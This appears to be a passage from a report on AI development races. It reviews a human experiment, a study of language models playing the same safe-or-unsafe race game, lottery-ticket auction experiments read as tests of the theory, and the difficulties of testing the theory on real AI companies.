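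### People in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in the round, whatever the rival did:

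| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player with the most steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe. If the maximum risk was 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Losers faced no setback and kept what they had earned in each round.

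The game comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which models developers who gradually copy the strategies that earn the most. Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, and the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way. If unsafe developers have less than a 33 percent chance of a setback, unsafe development spreads, and it is also best for developers as a group. If the chance is above 78 percent, safe development spreads. Between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe development spreads even though everybody would do better if all developers were safe.

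Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum risk at 10, 60 or 90 percent, so one level falls in each of these ranges. They also adapted the model to their game. The table compares the model's predictions for players who make few mistakes with what people did from the second round on. The points are averages for each player.

| Maximum risk | Points if both always choose Safe | Points if both always choose Unsafe | Predicted Unsafe choices | Actual Unsafe choices |
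|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | Almost all | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | Almost all | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | Almost none | 56.4% |

People responded much less to the risk than the model predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would choose Safe more often when the risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no difference. A winner who chose Unsafe at the average rate had a 33 percent chance of losing everything when the risk was 60 percent and a 51 percent chance when it was 90 percent (the text's own calculation). The model matches the observed choices only if its players often act at random.

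People chose Unsafe more often when the maximum risk was only 10 percent, but the players at that level also differed from those at the other levels. The researchers added the 10 percent level after seeing the first results, and South Africans made up 69 percent of its players, compared with 23 percent at the 60 percent level. Once the analysis accounts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the levels are no longer statistically significant.

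Attitude to risk did not predict behaviour either. Before the race, each player chose one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed payment to a gamble that paid either 2 or 70 points. Players who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

#### Did falling behind make people less safe?

The paper's title refers to a result that the researchers had not planned to test. Across 2,888 choices by 338 people, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. However, this pattern depends on what the two players did in the previous round. The next table shows how the odds of choosing Unsafe change with each step a player is ahead (calculated here from the paper's estimates).

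| Previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both players chose Safe | −26% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −7% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +19% |
| Both players chose Unsafe | +23% |

Players who are behind therefore take more risks only if their own last choice was Safe. If it was Unsafe, players who are ahead are more likely to choose Unsafe again. The estimate for the first row is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's choice in the first round. When the analysis uses a single effect for all four situations, players who are ahead choose Unsafe slightly more often, but this effect is not significant at the 5 percent level.

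All players move at the same speed, so a player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival. Leaders therefore include many people who were inclined to take risks from the start. Their risk-taking could hide a real tendency to become more careful when ahead, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

The evidence that people copy their rivals is stronger. When the players are level, the odds that someone who has just chosen Safe will switch to Unsafe are about 1.8 times as high if their rival chose Unsafe. But this may be partly because some pairs contain two risk-takers. In the analysis the researchers planned in advance, which allows for differences between pairs, the figure falls to 1.3 and is just short of significance (p = 0.057).

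#### What the experiment can test

The experiment tests how people respond to a visible lead, not whether more capable developers are more careful. Players start equal, so nobody has a capability advantage to give up for safety. They also see each other's last choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk, so they never have to guess how strong a rival is.

Two models make the closest predictions. In the race with public information, the runner-up is less careful than the leader, and in Stafford and colleagues' model, a developer that is behind may gamble. The results after two Safe choices fit both predictions, but the results after an Unsafe choice do not.

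The setback harms only the winner, so the loser has no stake in the winner's safety, whereas an AI disaster could harm everybody. The setback is still close to the theory's basic race at an enmity of 1, because a losing developer there gets nothing whether the winner is safe or not.

As in the race without luck, a tiny advantage decides who wins. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, one Unsafe choice is enough to gain that advantage. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that choice carries a 10 percent chance of a setback but raises a player's expected earnings from 59 points to 99 (the text's own calculation). Players therefore have a reason to choose Unsafe once even when the maximum risk is very high.

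### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to seven language models. Each model played against a copy of itself. The table compares how often people and five of the models chose Unsafe.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
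| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, but still chose it more than half the time at the highest risk level, where the theory predicts they would almost never choose it. The two GPT models' choices hardly changed with the risk. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but did not necessarily play like them. Individual people ranged from almost always choosing Safe to almost always choosing Unsafe, while most of the models showed a narrower set of patterns.

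Of the other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe in 22 percent of the first five rounds and Claude Opus 5 in 33 percent. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. If it played equally often at each risk level, its average implies that it also almost always chose Safe at 60 percent risk.

This pattern differs from the theory's prediction at the middle level, but two players who behave alike earn the most points by following it. They do slightly better if both choose Unsafe when the maximum risk is 10 percent, and much better if both choose Safe at the higher levels. A model playing against a copy of itself may therefore reach a result that two rivals could not. It might behave differently against another model, and the study does not establish how it made its choices.

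#### Position and instructions

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using the two GPT models. With no instructions about risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20 percent of its decisions when it was leading or tied for the lead, and in 33 percent when it was last. When the researchers told it to be tolerant of risk, the order reversed: leaders chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time and players in last place 50 percent. The researchers suggest this happens because frequent Unsafe choices put a player in the lead, which is the same problem as in the experiment with people. Without instructions about risk, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time, whatever its position.

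Those instructions affected the models' choices far more than position did. Telling a model to accept the most risk instead of the least raised its share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that used AI agents to make such decisions could greatly change their behaviour with one sentence in the instructions. The results provide little evidence of how the models would weigh speed against safety without the instructions.

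The number of players had no clear effect. GPT-5-nano's share of Unsafe choices was 16 percent with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. The basic model predicts less safety with each extra rival, but the points for each choice also changed with the number of players, so these results don't isolate the effect of adding rivals.

#### Do the models understand the game?

A language model can give a valid answer in every round without keeping track of the race. To check for this, Pham and colleagues asked another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, questions about the game. It correctly answered 97 percent of the questions about the rules and all of those about the points for a single round, but only 22 percent of those about updating the state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected earnings.

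The wording of the game also changed Qwen's choices. When the researchers presented the game as a technology race, Qwen chose Safe every time at all three risk levels. When they kept the same rules but used other stories, it chose Unsafe up to about a third of the time.

Because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a small model, its mistakes do not show that the seven models in the main comparison made the same ones. But Pham and colleagues did not give those seven the same test, so a model's failure to respond to risk could come from either its strategy or errors in its arithmetic.

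The language models are given the same information as the human players, including their rivals' progress. Pham and colleagues note that their game leaves out uncertainty about real capabilities. Neither study can therefore test the rule that sets safety according to a developer's private capability.

### Auctions paid in lottery tickets

Older experiments come closer to testing that rule. At an enmity of 1, the basic race is equivalent to a first-price auction in which a bid represents performance and the winner's profit represents the winner's safety level. Experimenters have run many such auctions, in which each bidder knows only its own value for the item.

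In a cash auction, a bidder who dislikes risk may bid more, giving up some profit for a better chance of winning. Dislike of risk gives a developer in the race no such reason to cut safety. The developer gets either a safe win or nothing, so it can only try to make a safe win as likely as possible.

Paying bidders in lottery tickets removes this difference. Each unit of profit earns one ticket for a fixed prize, so a bidder's chance of getting the prize is its chance of winning the auction times its share of the tickets. This has the same form as a developer's payoff in the race. Bidders should then choose the bid that makes the prize most likely, however much they dislike risk.

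Cox, Smith and Walker (1985), in *Experimental Development of Sealed-Bid Auction Theory*, ran auctions with twelve people in groups of four. Each group took part in 20 auctions that paid in cash and then 20 that paid in lottery tickets. A computer drew each bidder's value at random, up to $10. In the ticket auctions, a bidder with a value of $8 who won with a bid of $6 received 200 of the 1,000 tickets, and so had a 20 percent chance of winning $7.50. If the tickets did not win, the bidder received $0.25, the same as the losing bidders. In terms of the race, this bidder has a capability of 0.8, a performance of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.2.

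In theory, each of four bidders should bid three quarters of their value. In the cash auctions, ten of the twelve people bid significantly more than that. Nine of those ten still did so when the payment was in tickets. Only six of the twelve lowered their bids on average. If developers behaved the same way, they would take fewer precautions than the equilibrium predicts.

#### The effect of experience

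Berg, Rietz and Dickhaut (2008), in *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences*, combined data from three sets of four-bidder auctions, including those in Walker, Smith and Cox's *Inducing Risk-Neutral Preferences* (1990). They found that how much bidders overbid depended on what they had done before.

The table shows the share of each extra unit of capability that goes to safety, calculated here from the slopes that Berg and colleagues report. With four developers, the theory predicts a share of 0.25.

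| Payment and earlier experience | Share of extra capability that goes to safety |
|---|---|
| Theory | 0.25 |
| Cash | 0.14 |
| Tickets, after cash auctions | 0.14 |
| Tickets, no earlier auctions | 0.20 |
| Tickets, after other ticket auctions | 0.24 |
| Tickets, after second-price ticket auctions | 0.26 |

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid the item's value. This lets people learn how the tickets work without also having to find a complicated strategy. People who had learned this way bid almost as the theory predicts.

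In every row, a higher value leads to a larger profit on average, so the more capable developer would choose more safety. This is the best experimental support for the theory's main prediction, because bidders know their own value but only the distribution of the others' values. The evidence applies to a race where capability is evenly spread, enmity is 1 and only the winner can cause a disaster.

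The evidence for the predicted amount of safety is weaker. In a race with four developers and a maximum capability of 1, the theory gives a disaster risk of 80 percent. With the table's share for newcomers paid in tickets, the risk would be 84 percent, and with the share for people used to cash auctions, 89 percent. These two figures are this report's own calculation and assume that the most capable developer still wins. They are probably too low, because the trend lines also show some overbidding at low values, which the shares in the table leave out.

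#### Why do people overbid?

Researchers disagree about whether paying people in lottery tickets makes them bid as if they were indifferent to risk, as intended. Cox and Oaxaca, in *Inducing risk-neutral preferences*, analysed data from many designs and concluded that it does not. Rietz (1993), in *Implementing and Testing Risk-Preference-Induction Mechanisms in Experimental Sealed-Bid Auctions*, concluded that it can if experimenters use the tickets carefully, but that switching people from cash to tickets makes the method less effective.

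For the race, the reason people overbid matters more than the tickets. If people overbid in cash auctions only because they dislike risking money, the result should not carry over to a developer that wants the highest chance of a safe win. But people may overbid because they misjudge their chance of winning or give it too little weight. Cox and colleagues point out that this explanation fits their data equally well, and Haruvy, Heinrich and Walker note that the two explanations are hard to separate in first-price auctions.

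A developer that made this mistake would cut safety too far. Suppose it acts as if its chance of winning were the square of the true chance, treating 60 percent as 36 percent. In a race with four developers, it would put 0.14 of each unit of capability into safety, the same share as in the cash auctions. In a race with two, a developer making this mistake with a capability of 0.9 would choose a safety level of 0.30 instead of 0.45 (this report's calculation).

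Experience seems to remove most of the overbidding, but the bidders had dozens of auctions to learn from. A developer might get only one attempt at a decisive AI race, so inexperienced bidders may be a better guide to how developers would behave, even though experienced bidders fit the theory more closely.

Early experiments with cash auctions found overbidding with four or more bidders but not with three, so the theory may describe a race between a few developers better than a crowded one. Cox and colleagues tested whether all the bidders in a group followed the same bidding rule and rejected this in 13 of 23 groups. The basic race assumes that developers share a rule. If they don't, a reckless developer can beat a more capable one, which makes disaster more likely.

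Lottery-ticket auctions could test more of the theory with small changes. The experimenter could represent an enmity below 1 by giving each loser some fraction of the number of tickets the winner earns. The experimenter could also draw values from two separate ranges, instead of one even spread, to test whether the strongest developer in a crowded leading group is less careful than the weakest.

### Comparing AI companies with the model

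In an auction experiment, the researcher assigns each player's capability and records their choice. With AI companies, outsiders must estimate both. They can test a company's released models but not those it keeps for internal use, which may include its strongest.

Rivals face the same problem, so information in the real race is neither fully private nor fully public. Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that hide recent progress for a limited time may be the closest match. This affects what a test should look for, because the theory predicts that a very capable company with a close rival will be reckless if capabilities are public, but not if they are private and evenly spread.

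#### What a safety rating measures

Comparing companies' rankings on capability with their rankings on an independent safety rating would be an indirect test of the theory, because these ratings can usually judge only what a company publishes or tells the assessors, such as its policies, test results and emergency plans. They cannot directly measure the model's safety level. A company could improve its policies and still become more dangerous if its systems became harder to control at the same time.

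Company size can also distort a rating. A large company can afford staff to write policies, publish reports and answer questionnaires. It would then score better than a small company even if its systems were no safer.

Figures on safety staff, spending or computing power don't measure a company's safety level, though they might seem more objective. If capability is evenly spread, the theory predicts that all developers below full safety give up the same share of their capability, so it doesn't predict that the more capable company spends a larger share on safety. If two companies both devoted 10 percent of their computing power to safety, the stronger one could have a higher, lower or equal safety level, depending on how much safety that computing power produces.

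#### Other reasons for a correlation

Even with a perfect measure of safety, there are few leading companies to compare. If an assessor ranked five companies by capability and by safety, and the two were unrelated, the rankings would still agree on the order of at least eight of the ten pairs of companies about 12 percent of the time (this report's calculation). Adding weaker companies would enlarge the sample, but many of them may not be competing for the same prize.

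Companies also differ in how much they mind losing. When both developers in a two-developer race have an enmity of 0.25, one with a capability of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.48. When both have an enmity of 1, one with a capability of 0.9 chooses only 0.45. A company that cares less about who wins could therefore be more careful than a more capable one, which would hide the effect of capability.

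Differences in values could also make safety investment and capability correlate, even where racing has no effect. A company with a reputation for caution may attract skilled researchers who want to work on safety, which would make it both more careful and more capable. Research on making models follow instructions reliably could have the same result, since customers may also want reliable models.

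Regulation is another possible cause. If a law requires more precautions from developers of the most powerful systems, the stronger companies will be more careful because they have to be. A rule that applied to every company equally could instead make them look alike, even if they would have chosen very different safety levels on their own.

#### Promises that depend on rivals

A company's promises can show whether it thinks about safety the way the theory assumes. For example, a company might promise to delay a dangerous system only if it is clearly ahead. This fits the race with public information, where a leader's safety level rises with its lead. But the promise may then add little, because the leader would have taken those precautions anyway. It also gives no protection in a close race, where the theory predicts the least care.

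A promise to keep a safeguard unless a rival releases a similar system without one is closer to the strategies in Fernández Domingos and Han's model that copy the rival's last move. Such a promise might deter a rival from going first if that rival would rather every company kept its safeguards. For this to work, each company has to see whether the other has kept its safeguards. If safeguards are mostly internal, a company could wrongly conclude that its rival has dropped them and drop its own.

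Promises of either kind are only weak evidence of what a company will do, because it may make them to satisfy regulators, reassure its staff or put pressure on competitors. Keeping costly precautions after losing a lead would be more informative, because a company following the public-information rule would cut them.

#### Reading a pause

A pause in training or a delayed release is also hard to interpret. A company might pause because it can slow down without losing its lead, as the theory suggests. Or it might have discovered a security problem, run short of chips, feared a lawsuit or found that the new model was not good enough to sell. Some of these reasons would apply even to a company with no rivals.

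The length of the pause doesn't show how much the company gave up either. A company that stops for two months may be losing two months of its lead, or it may be moving its staff and computing power to another project that will help it just as much. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know what the company would have done without the pause.

#### A better test

Following one company over time would avoid some of these problems, because its values and the laws that apply to it change more slowly than its position in the race. Suppose a rival unexpectedly releases a much stronger model. If the company had been ahead and then shortened the tests on its next model, this would support the idea that safety depends on the lead. Independent evaluators could record how long each model was tested and which problems remained at release.

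The best evidence would come from surprises about a rival's progress that had nothing to do with the company's own safety work. But as with Sputnik, if the rival's success also raised the stakes, we could not tell whether the company cut its tests because its rival was closer than it had thought or because losing now seemed worse.
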